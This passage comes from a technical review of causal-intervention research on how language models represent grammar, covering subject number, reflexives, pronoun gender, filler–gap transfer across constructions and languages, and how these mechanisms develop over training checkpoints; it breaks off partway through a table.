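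Their hypothesis is that a state is a sum of pairs, each of which binds a word to a role, such as "adjective of the subject". A word and a role each have their own vector, and the pair is the table of all products of their entries. Suppose "polite" is (1, 2), the role of object adjective is (1, 0) and the role of subject adjective is (0, 1). The two pairs are then:

| | Object adjective | Subject adjective |
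|---|---|---|
| First entry of "polite" | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Second entry of "polite" | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |

The same numbers appear in both pairs but in different cells, so the sum can record which noun is polite. A linear transformation then turns the summed table into a vector of the model's size. To move the adjective in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", one subtracts one pair and adds the other:

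new state = old state − (polite, object adjective) + (polite, subject adjective)

GPT-OSS should then behave as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

Unlike an interchange intervention, this uses no source sentence. It also differs from DAS because McCoy and colleagues train the vectors to reproduce the model's states rather than to change its output, which makes the success of an edit a more independent test.

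One task is to rewrite a past-tense sentence in the present tense. This requires agreement, because "stop" and "stops" show number but "stopped" doesn't. When the edits moved a modifier from the object to the subject, the output was correct 98% of the time for adjectives, 89% for prepositional phrases and 96% for relative clauses. Relative clauses are the most interesting case for agreement because they contain a verb of their own. In "The economists stopped the tourist that admired the museum", "admired" should become "admires", but if the clause moves to "economists", it should become "admire". Since "admired" doesn't show number, the new form has to come from the clause's new position.

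When McCoy and colleagues edited only a word's own position, replacing that word with another worked almost as well, but moving it to a new role worked much less well because other positions also encode the structure. A swap at a single position, as in CausalGym, may therefore miss much of what a model represents about structure, even if it captures a noun's number well.

Roles that record only word order also approximated the model's states fairly well, so a good approximation alone couldn't settle the question. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran edits that distinguish structure from word order, on the tense task and a task of turning active sentences into passive ones. Accuracy was high for edits based on structure and low for those based only on linear order. GPT-OSS's built-in position information can't explain this, because the model uses it only to compute attention and never adds it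 to the residual stream.

This is stronger evidence for structure than the agreement maps provide, but it doesn't locate a number variable, because the edits change many positions and layers at once and move words or phrases instead of changing the subject's number. The sentences are also simple, and the explicit rewriting task may draw on structure more than ordinary next-word prediction does.

### Reflexives

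Reflexives also depend on the subject's number, so they can show whether a model uses that information for more than verb agreement. The sentence openings in CausalGym, such as "The farmer behind the actors embarrassed", end with a past-tense verb, which has the same form for singular and plural subjects. The model therefore has to get the number from "farmer" or from a position that has already received it.

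At "actors", the model has to predict a verb, which might be "is" or "are", so the state there may already encode the number of "farmer". When the model reaches "embarrassed", it could read that number from the state at "actors" or go back to "farmer". Mapping the effects of swaps by position and layer would distinguish these routes. If the model reads the number from "actors", swapping the state there in the middle layers should change the reflexive. If it goes back to "farmer", only swaps at "farmer" and "embarrassed" should have an effect.

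Reflexives add a complication that agreement doesn't have, because "himself", the singular answer in CausalGym's examples, is masculine, while "themselves" has no gender. After a swap from "farmers" to "farmer", the score therefore depends partly on how strongly the model associates "farmer" with men. "Herself" would also be grammatical, but any probability that shifts to it doesn't count toward the score.

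This might explain a pattern in the scores. Copying the whole vector transfers everything about the source noun, including any expectations about gender, while the difference-in-means direction should mostly transfer the average difference between singular and plural. The table shows the difference-in-means score as a percentage of the whole-vector score, calculated from the task scores that Arora and colleagues report:

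| Model | Subject–verb agreement | Reflexives | Pronoun gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-70m | 88% | 68% | 36% |
| pythia-410m | 88% | 48% | 36% |
| pythia-1b | 80% | 49% | 34% |
| pythia-6.9b | 76% | 49% | 36% |

The difference between the averages gives a single direction that captures most of the effect on agreement but only about half of the effect on reflexives in the three larger models. A linear probe finds a single direction that captures much more of the effect on reflexives, 84% in pythia-6.9b. The difference between the averages may do worse on reflexives because of the nouns' gender expectations, but the extra word between the subject and the answer could also matter.

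### Pronouns and world knowledge

CausalGym's pronoun task uses openings like "John walked because" and "Jane walked because". It is easy for all but the smallest model, which is right 58% of the time. The 70-million-parameter model is right 95% of the time, and all the larger ones at least 99%. Swaps work on this task, but it is less clear what they locate.

The expected pronoun depends on the usual genders of first names and on who the next clause is likely to be about, so the pronoun task mixes world knowledge with grammar. In agreement tasks, the subject's number alone determines the correct verb form.

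Each sentence in the task also has only one name, so a model that tracked the gender of recent names would get every item right without linking the pronoun to anyone. One could rule this out with the gender equivalent of an attractor, by comparing "Jane's brother walked because" with "Jane's sister walked because". "Jane" is the same in both, so a swap at "brother" would have to change the pronoun despite the name's influence. Repeating the comparison with "John's" would show whether that influence is large.

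Difference-in-means captures only about a third of the whole-vector effect on pronouns. Names differ in many ways besides gender, and the average difference over a short list of names probably includes much of this other variation. Liu and Chen's planted pathways also diverted DAS most often on gender. A high DAS score for pronoun gender is therefore weaker evidence for a localised variable than the same score for number.

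Winograd-type sentences show that resolving a pronoun can require world knowledge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Grammar allows both readings in both sentences, so a reader can choose between them only by using knowledge about objects and containers.

Yamakoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Interventions Expose Implicit Situation Models for Commonsense Language Understanding*, intervened on transformers reading such sentences. They found a fairly small circuit of attention heads that carries information from the deciding word, like "big", and guides which noun the pronoun attends to. They also tested closely matched sentences whose syntax was enough to settle the reference. Their results suggest that the models resolve the two kinds of sentence through different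 pathways.

In an agreement pair, the subject is the word that differs, so the map traces the subject's number. In a Winograd pair, the nouns and the pronoun stay the same and only the deciding word changes, so the map traces how that word affects the choice between the nouns. That effect could involve size, containers and anything else relevant to whether one object fits inside another, and no single binary property has to carry it all the way through the model. The effect may also take quite a different route in a sentence that depends on, say, who would be afraid of whom.

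Tracking which person a sentence is about seems to take more than one dimension even without such knowledge. Schiffman also studied indirect object identification, the task about Mary and John, where the right answer is the name that isn't repeated. Flipping a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions at the final word reversed the answer in all six models, but removing that subspace left the answer mostly intact. To disrupt the behaviour, Schiffman also had to intervene at the repeated name, and the two subspaces together needed 16 to 143 dimensions, whereas one dimension at one position was enough for agreement.

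A single direction at the repeated name was enough to decode the answer, but intervening on it didn't reliably control the answer. The answer reversed in every model only when the intervention also swapped the difference between the two names. The answer evidently depends on both the fact that a name was repeated and which name it was. Although indirect object identification doesn't test pronouns, a pronoun with two possible antecedents poses a similar problem, and a method restricted to one direction could easily miss some of the information the model uses to resolve it.

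### One number variable or several

The agreement results could mean that a model computes the subject's number once and uses it wherever the grammar requires it, or that it has separate mechanisms for different sentence structures that happen to give the same answer.

The axis in the late layers works across five templates and affects "has" and "have" as well as "be". This fits a single variable, but we would also expect something like it if the model had several mechanisms, because their results must be combined before it can choose between "is" and "are". The axis was extracted from all five templates together, so its success on them doesn't show that an axis from one template would work on another.

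McCoy and colleagues offer a more general argument for shared variables. They trained their word and role vectors on sentences in which certain words never appeared in certain roles, such as "scientist" as the subject. The vectors still worked on sentences where "scientist" was the subject, which would be hard to explain if the model had a separate code for each combination of word and role. This suggests that the model represents "subject" the same way for different nouns, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same pathway to carry the subject's number to every verb.

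The evidence for several mechanisms comes mostly from earlier in the process. Finlayson and colleagues found different sets of neurons for different structures, and Lasri and colleagues found different encodings for nouns and verbs. Yao and colleagues' circuit carries over to sentences with relative clauses but fails when an adverb comes before the verb, so it is mixed evidence. Liu and Chen's results for Pythia-6.9B also suggest that number is present along more than one direction.

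These findings are compatible if the model stores number at the subject in much the same way in every sentence, moves it by different routes, and turns it into a common signal just before the verb. That is probably the best current guess, but the claim about storage is the least tested. CausalGym learns and tests each direction on the same task, so we can't tell from its scores whether two tasks share a direction.

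Its templates could be used to test whether the verb and the reflexive depend on the same stored number. One could learn a direction at "guard" from the verb-agreement prompt "The guard behind the managers", then swap along it at "farmer" in "The farmer behind the actors embarrassed". If "themselves" became more likely than "himself", the two would share a stored number. If this worked at the subject, but a direction learned just before the verb didn't work just before the reflexive, the model would store number once and use it in two ways.

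## Testing whether one mechanism serves several constructions or languages

The proposed swap between verb agreement and reflexives is a transfer test, which applies a direction learned on one construction to another. Researchers have run such tests between English filler–gap constructions, and between languages for number, gender and filler–gap dependencies.

### How a transfer test works

Take embedded questions and clefts as an example.

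1. Learn a direction with DAS at one layer and position, using only embedded questions such as "I know that the man liked" and "I know who the man liked".
2. Keep the direction fixed, and take a base and a source that are both clefts: "It was clear that the man liked" and "It was the boy that the man liked".
3. Swap along the fixed direction at the same layer and the matching position.
4. Check whether the prediction moves from an object ("the boy") to a full stop.
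5. Repeat the swap on sentences where a filler–gap mechanism should make no difference.

If the direction scores 8 on new embedded questions and 6 on clefts, 75% of its effect transfers.

DAS chooses a direction for its effect on the training construction, so success there is fairly weak evidence. The direction might only separate "who" from "that". The clefts instead contrast "clear" with "the boy", and the direction was not trained to affect them. If the swap also works on the clefts, the model's states must have something in common in the two constructions.

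Even when an intervention transfers between constructions, the shared effect could be trivial, such as making a full stop more likely, so the controls matter as much as the transfer score. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the model might represent the filler along a different direction in clefts but still use the same mechanism to process it later.

### Seven English constructions

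Boguraev and colleagues ran this test on the seven filler–gap constructions in their templates. They used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and got similar results in all three. In one set of experiments, they learned each direction from a single construction. In the other, they learned it from six and tested it on the seventh. Each direction came from sentences with only animate or only inanimate fillers, so they could also test the effect of changing "who" to "what". They used their agreement and transitivity tasks as controls.

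In one-clause sentences, the directions had significantly larger effects on left-out constructions than on either control at every position, even when animacy also changed. In two-clause sentences, this was true at nearly every position.

Boguraev and colleagues also fitted a regression to the scores from the second set of experiments. Its coefficients give an average log odds-ratio for each combination of construction and animacy, here for the 1.4-billion-parameter model at the best layer for each position:

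| Position | Trained construction, same animacy | Trained construction, other animacy | Left-out construction, same animacy | Left-out construction, other animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler ("who") | 4.04 | 1.16 | 1.98 | 0.54 |
| Article ("the") | 3.97 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.83 |
| Noun ("man") | 2.99 | 1.59 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| Verb ("liked") | 11.55 | 7.09 | 10.83 | 6.77 |

With matching animacy, a construction left out of the training set gets 94% of the score of a trained one at the verb, but only half at the filler. We would expect this if the model recognises fillers differently in different constructions and then turns the results into a common signal. The verb is also where a direction could most easily succeed by simply promoting a full stop. However, such a direction should work on the transitivity control too.

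Animacy has a surprisingly large effect, given that the usual account of these constructions gives it no role. At the filler, switching between "who" and "what" within a training construction reduces transfer more than moving to a new construction with the same kind of filler. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the lexical boost in psycholinguistics, where people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just met is stronger when the two sentences share words.

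Some of the drop could also come from the change in vocabulary rather than from animacy, because the inanimate sentences have different verbs ("built" instead of "liked") and often different answers ("it" instead of "him").

### Frequent and rare constructions

Learned directions transfer much better between some pairs of constructions than others. To describe the pattern, Boguraev and colleagues draw a network with an arrow from one construction to another whenever a direction learned on the first works well enough on the second. A construction with strong outgoing arrows is a source, and one with strong incoming arrows is a sink. They repeat the analysis with many cut-offs for "well enough" and combine the results.

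They expected frequent constructions to be sources of transfer and rare ones to be sinks. In a corpus of 16,622 sentences from the web, they counted 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions, 82 main-clause questions, 20 clefts, 6 pseudo-clefts and 6 topicalisations. This corpus isn't Pythia's training data, so the counts are only a rough guide. Rarer constructions did tend to receive more transfer, especially pseudo-clefts. Frequent constructions tended to pass more on, but only weakly.

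Relative clauses and topicalisation are clear exceptions. Relative clauses are the most frequent construction, but directions learned on them transfer poorly to the others. Topicalisation is one of the two rarest, but directions learned on other constructions transfer little to it.

Boguraev and colleagues explain both by similarity. They compared constructions on four properties:

- the kind of filler
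- whether the clause has inverted word order, as in "did the man like"
- what the clause is embedded under
- whether the speaker moves the phrase for emphasis or because grammar requires it

Matching on each of these properties was associated with stronger transfer at two or more positions, and matching on what the clause is embedded under was associated with it at all four. Relative clauses are the only construction in the set that attaches to a noun, and under the paper's classification, topicalisation is the only one with a full phrase as its filler. Neither has a closely similar construction at the other end of the frequency scale.

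On this account, frequent constructions occur often enough for a model to develop a robust mechanism for each, and the model handles rare ones by reusing the mechanisms of similar frequent ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. There are only seven constructions, the two kinds of embedded question share one frequency count, and two of the seven don't fit the frequency pattern. With four properties to choose from, one could find something unusual about almost any exception.

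### Across a clause boundary

Boguraev and colleagues also took directions learned on one-clause sentences like "I know who the man liked" and tested them on two-clause ones like "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The effect was above chance at "who", "the" and "nurse". It fell at "said", then gradually recovered and was clearly above chance again at "liked".

The early success is unsurprising. A left-to-right model has no information at "nurse" that a second clause is coming, so there is no reason for its processing to differ up to that point.

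The fall at "said" does not rule out a shared mechanism. In a one-clause sentence, the model has to predict the gap at the verb, whereas at "said" it has to retain the filler for later. A direction that encodes both "there is a filler" and "the object is missing here" should therefore fail at "said", even if the model tracks the filler in the same way in both kinds of sentence. Given the recovery at the final verb, Boguraev and colleagues go too far when they say in their introduction that generalisation does not seem to extend across clause boundaries.

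### Why retraining found so little sharing

Behavioural studies had given more negative results. In *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) retrained the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues on its original 90 million words of Wikipedia plus 864 short sentences. Half of these were clefts, such as "It is these snacks that Mary bought today", and half were similar sentences without a gap, such as "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today". If the network represented all filler–gap dependencies in the same way, training on clefts should improve its performance on the others.

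They measured surprisal after the verb. A filler should make a gap less surprising and an object more surprising. The statistic below combines the two effects and is negative when the network shows the right pattern overall:

| Construction tested | Original network | With extra clefts | With extra topicalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded questions | −0.91 | −0.95 | −1.13 |
| Clefts | −0.95 | −1.02 | −0.61 |
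| "These snacks are tough to buy" | −1.89 | −1.88 | −1.87 |
| Topicalisation | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Training the network on extra clefts didn't help with topicalisation. Training it on 864 sentences from the topicalisation template wasn't enough either, since the final value of −0.12 isn't statistically significant. After this training, a fronted phrase made the network assign a higher probability to a gap, but not a lower probability to an object in the gap's place. Howitt and colleagues conclude that the network learns each construction separately.

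This conflicts with the transfer results less than it seems to. The original network already handled three of the four constructions, so it still had to learn the basic dependency only in topicalisation. Topicalisation is also the rare construction that received little transfer in Pythia. The evidence from islands, places where grammar forbids a gap, was mixed. Extra clefts improved the network's behaviour on islands in clefts, seemed to help a little in embedded questions, and made it worse in the "tough" sentences.

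Retraining shows whether examples of one construction change what a network learns about another, while a swap shows whether a trained network already represents the two alike. A network could learn each construction separately and still encode them along one direction, because they all have the same consequence at the verb. Even a good shared mechanism for fillers won't help if the network doesn't recognise "These snacks," as a filler.

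The models also differ, since Pythia is a much larger transformer trained on far more text. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Desai and Nair found transfer between questions and topicalisation in a small transformer trained on child-sized data. Some of the behavioural evidence was also positive. According to Boguraev and colleagues, a 2020 study by Bhattacharya and van Schijndel used a method modelled on human priming experiments and found representations shared across several filler–gap constructions.

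### The same attention heads

Two constructions could leave similar information in the residual stream even if different parts of the network put it there. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) therefore examines individual attention heads and MLPs using activation patching, which is vanilla interchange applied to the output of one component.

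The experiments used the same seven filler–gap constructions, with words drawn from a list of 4,275. The controls were sentences like "Paris / Rome is the capital of", where the correct next word depends on an earlier word that is not a filler.

In pythia-1b, the same three heads stood out in all the filler–gap constructions, two in the eighth of the 16 layers and one in the tenth. Their depth matches the point where information about the filler appears in the residual stream at the last word. The control showed a different pattern. A small set of natural sentences gave similar results to the templates. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a few heads in common across constructions.

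Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of the three heads by a constant and tested the model on BLiMP. Constants above 1 improved accuracy on the filler–gap sets or left it unchanged where it was already near the maximum. These sets included gaps in subject position, which Kumon and Yanaka's own sentences didn't contain. Accuracy also rose on islands, reflexives, polarity items and quantifiers, and on agreement when a phrase separated the subject from the verb, so the heads are not specific to filler–gap dependencies. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads capture hierarchical structure more generally, but they may only carry several kinds of grammatical information to the last word.

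Constructions that share heads may still use different directions. A head could encode the filler's presence along one direction in questions and another in clefts, and activation patching would give the same map for both. Different heads could also write to the same direction. The two studies therefore complement each other, since one tests whether constructions share components and the other tests whether they share directions.

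Kumon and Yanaka got a different result for polarity items. They tested eight contexts that allow "any", including "No patient", "if the guest eats" and "the fastest kid that had liked". With "No", the information reached the last word in earlier layers than in other contexts, and conditionals and superlatives relied on different heads and MLPs. Linguists once hoped to explain all such contexts by one property, that they allow inferences from the general to the specific, such as from "No guest ate fruit" to "No guest ate apples". Kumon and Yanaka mention a 2021 study in which Jumelet and colleagues argued for a uniform mechanism of this kind in an LSTM, but see no sign of one in Pythia.

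Their maps are good evidence against a single route but weaker evidence against a single property, because a model could compute the same property in several ways. Learning a direction on "No" and testing it on "if" would be a more direct way to check for a shared property.

### When the words change

Kumon and Yanaka repeated the leave-one-out test with DAS. They tested each direction on two sets of sentences from the construction they had left out, one with the training vocabulary and one with new words and a new template. In the residual stream, DAS scored much worse on the second set, while the maps from activation patching stayed the same.

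*言語モデルにおける共通統語メカニズムの分析* (九門 and 谷中, 2026), a shorter Japanese conference paper by the same researchers, draws a sharper conclusion but was not peer reviewed. Earlier DAS studies found their largest effects at the last word in late layers. The Japanese paper argues that these late-layer effects don't carry over to new data, and that syntactic processing happens in the early and middle layers. DAS may overstate the role of the late layers because its training rewards any increase in the probability of the answer.

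This is a serious problem for the filler–gap transfer results, though it doesn't invalidate them, because the templates of Boguraev and colleagues reuse the same nouns, verbs and answers across constructions. The comparison with activation patching is a little unfair to DAS, since patching copies the whole state afresh for each pair and has no learned direction that could fail on new words. The second test set also changed both the vocabulary and the template, so we can't tell which change hurt DAS's performance.

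### Fifteen languages

The same test works between languages. If a direction learned on English agreement also changes the verb in Bulgarian, the model probably represents number in a similar way in both. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues tried this in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). Two of the models, mGPT and tiny-aya-base, were designed to be multilingual. The other two are Llama 3.2 models, which weren't specifically trained to be multilingual.

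| Phenomenon | Languages | English openings | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject number | 12 | The man / men near the cabinet | is / are |
| Pronoun gender | 13 | James / Mary lied because | he / she |
| Filler–gap | 7 | I know that / what she saw | the / full stop |

English, German, Dutch, French, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian appear in all three rows. Spanish, Portuguese, Romanian, Galician, Farsi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean appear in one or two. Chinese, for example, has no grammatical number to test.

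Some transfers are quite demanding. German puts the verb at the end of an embedded clause, so "Ich weiß, was sie" ("I know what she") continues with "sah" ("saw"). To transfer, a filler direction from English, where the correct next token is a full stop, has to make a verb more likely in German.

The first of two main controls applied each direction to the other two phenomena. The second replaced the correct answers with arbitrary words ("dog" and "give"). Transfer between languages was significantly higher than in both controls for all three phenomena, in every model and at every position. For number, the second control is stricter than necessary because it pairs plural subjects with "give", which can be a plural verb form, as can its German and Dutch equivalents.

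Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues measured grammatical similarity between languages with a database of syntactic features, and found that transfer tended to be stronger between more similar languages at all nine combinations of phenomenon and position. Language family explained less, as transfer within a family was significantly higher than transfer in general at only some positions for number and gender, and at none for filler–gap dependencies.

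However, languages with similar grammar also tend to share words and pieces of words, and these measures were all correlated, so we can't tell from this study whether grammar itself is responsible. A direction might only encode translations of the same nouns ("man", "Mann", "uomo"). Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues argue that the link with grammatical similarity is evidence against this, but shared vocabulary could produce the same link. Their finding that transfer also exceeds the controls between languages with different scripts is better evidence.

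They also tested the directions with new correct answers, such as "has" and "have" instead of "is" and "are". Transfer between languages still beat the arbitrary words in all 12 combinations of model and position for number, but in only four of 12 for filler–gap dependencies, where a comma replaced the full stop. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the small number of languages and the very high scores within each language, which make the relative transfer look low. The choice of control words may also contribute. The control pairs "dog" with the sentences that have no filler, where a noun could start an object. A genuine filler direction should therefore make "dog" less likely, which would count as success on the control.

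Frequency didn't have the effect that the English results suggested. In mGPT, the languages that passed on the most transfer also tended to receive the most, so there were hubs instead of sources and sinks. The table shows how strongly a language's score as a hub correlated with its average grammatical similarity to the other languages and with its amount of training text:

| Phenomenon | Grammatical similarity | Training text |
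|---|---|---|
| Subject number | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Filler–gap | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues conclude that the amount of training text has little effect. That fits their results for number and filler–gap dependencies, but the correlation for gender is 0.72, which is not small. They acknowledge that correlations over 7 to 13 languages are only suggestive.

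They also note that most of the languages are widely spoken, that all the sentences come from templates, and that a direction doesn't reveal the whole mechanism. Arabic, for instance, has a dual as well as a singular and a plural, so a direction from English might transfer less well to it, but the lower score wouldn't show how the model handles the dual.

### What graded transfer supports

Transfer well above the controls but well below 100% could mean that the model applies one rule imperfectly, that it has separate but overlapping heuristics for each construction, or that the constructions share only surface cues.

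How far transfer falls short depends on animacy and on how similar the constructions or languages are. If the model had one rule with random errors, the shortfall should be about the same everywhere, so this variation seems to favour several overlapping mechanisms. But the method can produce this variation by itself, even if the model's variable is exactly the same in every construction.

In an invented example, the state has two coordinates. The first records whether there is a filler, and does so in the same way in every construction. The second distinguishes "who" from "that". Going from base to source changes the state by (2, 2) in embedded questions and by (2, 0) in clefts, where "who" and "that" don't mark whether there is a filler. The output depends only on the first coordinate.

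| Direction | Change in first coordinate, questions | Change in first coordinate, clefts | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| (0.92, 0.38) | 2.41 | 1.71 | 71% |

DAS selects the second direction because it has a larger effect on the training construction. The researcher would then measure 71% transfer, although the model's own filler variable is fully shared. A construction that also used "who" and "that" would get a higher score than the cleft, so transfer would appear to increase with similarity. Training DAS to match the network's natural effect, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did, should remove some of this artefact. None of the transfer studies has trained DAS this way.

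The simplest surface cue, a general push towards a full stop, doesn't fit the results, because transfer to the transitivity control is much weaker. Subtler cues are harder to exclude for filler–gap dependencies, because DAS does worse with new words and a new template, and transfer between languages is less reliable with new answers. Number directions transfer to new answers much better, so the case for an abstract variable is stronger for number.

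For filler–gap dependencies, I'd guess the model detects different fillers in partly different ways, then uses a few of the same heads to carry the result to the verb. The three shared heads fit this, as does the better transfer at the verb than at the filler. A stricter test would be to learn a direction from several constructions with a large vocabulary, then apply it to a held-out construction with new nouns, verbs and answers.

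Even a clean result wouldn't settle whether the model follows a rule, because linguists don't agree on how systematic behaviour must be to count as rule-governed. Boguraev and colleagues point out that nearly all syntactic theories allow exceptions, and that people's handling of these constructions also varies.

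## Following grammatical mechanisms through training

Nearly all the mechanisms described so far come from fully trained models. Experiments on a finished model can show how information about the subject's number moves through it, but not when the model learned that mechanism or whether it used a different one earlier. Researchers can study these questions in Pythia and a few other open model families, because their developers publish checkpoints from throughout training.

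### The procedure

Suppose we want to know when a model begins to carry the number of "key" to the last word before the verb. This means repeating the usual experiment many times:

1. Choose the checkpoints, most of them early, when models learn most of their grammar.
2. Measure the model's behaviour at each one with a two-sided test.
3. Learn a new direction at each checkpoint, for every layer and region.
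4. Swap along that direction on new pairs, and plot the score beside the behaviour.
5. Do the same at step 0, before any training, and subtract the result from the later scores.

The direction has to be relearned at each checkpoint because training keeps changing the state space. But relearning it only shows that the model encodes number somewhere at each checkpoint. Testing whether the model encodes number in the same way would require applying a direction learned at one checkpoint to a later one.

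The step-0 score is subtracted because DAS can steer even an untrained network. If DAS scores 1.5 at step 0, 1.6 at step 512 and 6.5 at step 2000, the corrected scores are 0, 0.1 and 5, whereas the raw scores would suggest a weak mechanism from the start. The correction is only partial, because DAS may have more to exploit in a trained network than in a random one. Running a control task at every checkpoint would help.

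Early in training, scores that are percentages of the model's own preference can also be inflated, because that preference is still small. If the average agreement gap is 0.02 and removing a component changes it by 0.05, the component's necessity is 250%. For this reason, Yao and colleagues leave the earliest checkpoints out of their ranking of attention heads.

The spacing of the public checkpoints also limits how closely anyone can follow training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) lists 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model: one before training, ten at increasing intervals up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1000 to step 143,000. Pythia reads about two million tokens per step, so checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are separated by about two billion tokens. Pythia learns agreement between steps 512 and 2000, and the only checkpoint between them is at step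 1000.

Compute time is another limit. Yao and colleagues needed about two minutes on one GPU to train a direction for one layer. At that rate, training directions for a template with six regions in a 16-layer model would take over three hours per checkpoint, or about three weeks for all 154.

### Polarity items and filler–gap dependencies in pythia-1b

Arora and colleagues used DAS to follow two of CausalGym's harder tasks through the training of pythia-1b. In the polarity task, an opening like "No / The athlete that loved the ministers has landed" is followed by "any" or "some". In the filler–gap task, an opening like "My friend reported who / that the uncle forged the painting with the help of" is followed by a full stop or "him".

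| Task | Checkpoint | Where swaps have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Step 1000 | "No" in all layers but the last, and "landed" |
| Polarity | Step 2000 | "has" joins in the middle layers, and the effect at "No" shrinks to the early layers |
| Polarity | Step 3000 | "that" joins |
| Filler–gap | Step 2000 | "who", the first "the", and the final "of" |
| Filler–gap | After step 10,000 | "forged" joins |

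At step 1000, swapping the state at "No" changes the prediction even near the top of the network, so late layers must get the negation directly from that word. By step 2000, the swap no longer has this effect in late layers, because other positions already hold the information by the middle layers. Arora and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to move information directly from the word that differs to the position where it makes the prediction, and only later learns to route it through intermediate positions.

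The polarity task fits this description well, but the filler–gap task fits it less well because its first map already includes "the", which is neither the filler nor the final word.

### How discrete are the stages?

Arora and colleagues also claim that the model learns both mechanisms in discrete stages, not gradually. This is hard to judge because steps 1000, 2000 and 3000 are consecutive public checkpoints, and each change on the polarity task happened between two of them. A smooth change that took 800 steps between two checkpoints would look the same as a sudden jump.

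The maps can also make gradual growth look like a series of stages. If the effect at "has" rose steadily from 0 to 5 over several thousand steps, the cell for "has" would be blank on one map, faint on the next and dark on the third.

DAS also found an effect in the untrained model, and the maps show raw scores without subtracting that effect. This is mainly a problem for interpreting weak effects and deciding when a mechanism first appears. The later changes are less affected, because a constant background can't explain why "has" becomes important after step 1000.

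The evidence for the order of events is stronger than the evidence that they were sudden. We can tell that intermediate positions come later without knowing whether each one took 50 steps or 900 to develop. Settling whether the changes were sudden would require retraining the model and saving it more often. Dahiya and Blondin had such a model for their own task, a separately trained Pythia with 160 million parameters and a checkpoint every 50 steps around the change they were studying.

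### A child-sized training set

By step 2000, Pythia has been trained on about four billion tokens, far more than any child hears. Desai and Nair therefore studied a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, trained on about 100 million words. The corpus comes from the BabyLM challenge and includes speech to children, subtitles from children's television and simplified Wikipedia articles. They used 19 checkpoints, ten within the first 10 million tokens and nine between 10 million and 100 million.

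At each checkpoint, they learned directions from questions like "Who did the teacher like" and from topicalised sentences like "Actually, the book the author read", then tested each direction on both constructions. Speech to children contains many questions but almost no topicalisation. The score is the log odds-ratio at the best layer for each position.

The effect grew steadily. It was about 0.8 after one million tokens, around 3 after 10 million, and above 8 only after about 50 million. At 100 million tokens, the scores were:

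| Direction learned on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Directions learned on topicalisation transferred better to questions than question directions did to topicalisation, although Desai and Nair had expected transfer to run mainly from the common construction to the rare one. This might be partly because questions are easier to shift in general, but a gap remains when each score is compared with that of a direction learned on the construction being tested. The topicalisation direction reaches 74% of that score on questions, while the question direction reaches only 63% on topicalisation.

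They suggest that the model's representation of questions may be more specific to that construction. But the difference was small, averaging 0.57 over training, and it disappeared in later checkpoints, by which time the model must have been trained on the same corpus several times. As in the larger models, transfer was also stronger when the fillers in the two sets of sentences matched in animacy.

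English-speaking children show some sensitivity to filler–gap dependencies at around 18 months and know them well between the ages of three and five. According to Desai and Nair, 10 million tokens corresponds to what a child has heard between the ages of two and five. They argue that a model learning as children do should show a strong effect after that much input, but theirs showed a weak one at best. They conclude that next-word prediction alone isn't enough, and that models of language acquisition need built-in biases specific to language.

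The finding that the effect grows slowly is convincing, but the conclusion about children depends on what counts as a strong effect. Desai and Nair treat a log odds-ratio of 3 to 6 as emerging or moderate and anything above 8 as strong, based on CausalGym's scores for small and large Pythia models. CausalGym's scores are averages over layers and 29 tasks, whereas Desai and Nair's come from the best layer, which makes a high score easier to reach. We also can't infer from a log odds-ratio how an 18-month-old would behave.

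An accuracy curve beside the causal one would help. DAS can find a large effect on a task the model fails, or little effect on one it performs well, so the model may not learn the construction at the point where the score passes 8. Desai and Nair also mention that punctuation could affect the results, because the answer with a gap is always a question mark or a full stop.

The checkpoint at 10 million tokens comes from partway through a longer run, and a model trained repeatedly on the same 10 million tokens might learn more from them. Results from one architecture trained in one way also can't show that every learner without language-specific biases would fail.

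### Agreement settles early, but its neurons don't

Yao and colleagues give the most detailed account so far of how a grammatical mechanism develops during training. They followed agreement across a prepositional phrase in pythia-1b and in ten training runs of pythia-410m with different random seeds.

The behaviour appears quickly. By step 2000, less than 2% of the way through training, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% on the two-sided test, ranging from 88.5% to 100%. By the end of training, the median had fallen to 91.7%, while the average gap between the two verbs' log probabilities had barely changed, from 3.35 to 3.39.

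Accuracy falls slightly while the gap stays the same or, in pythia-1b, grows, which Yao and colleagues find somewhat mysterious. The errors at the final checkpoint involve attractors, so nearby nouns may cause more errors in the finished model than they did at step 2000.

To see what happens inside, they estimated how many neurons at the subject's position it takes to control the verb:

1. Score every MLP neuron by multiplying its activity by the gradient of the agreement gap, which estimates how much the neuron favours the right verb.
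2. Rank the neurons by this score.
3. Find the smallest number of top neurons that together are at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient.

They tested group sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them, so the counts are estimates. The medians below are calculated from their results for the ten runs and rounded.

| Model | Step 2000 | 5000 | 8000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
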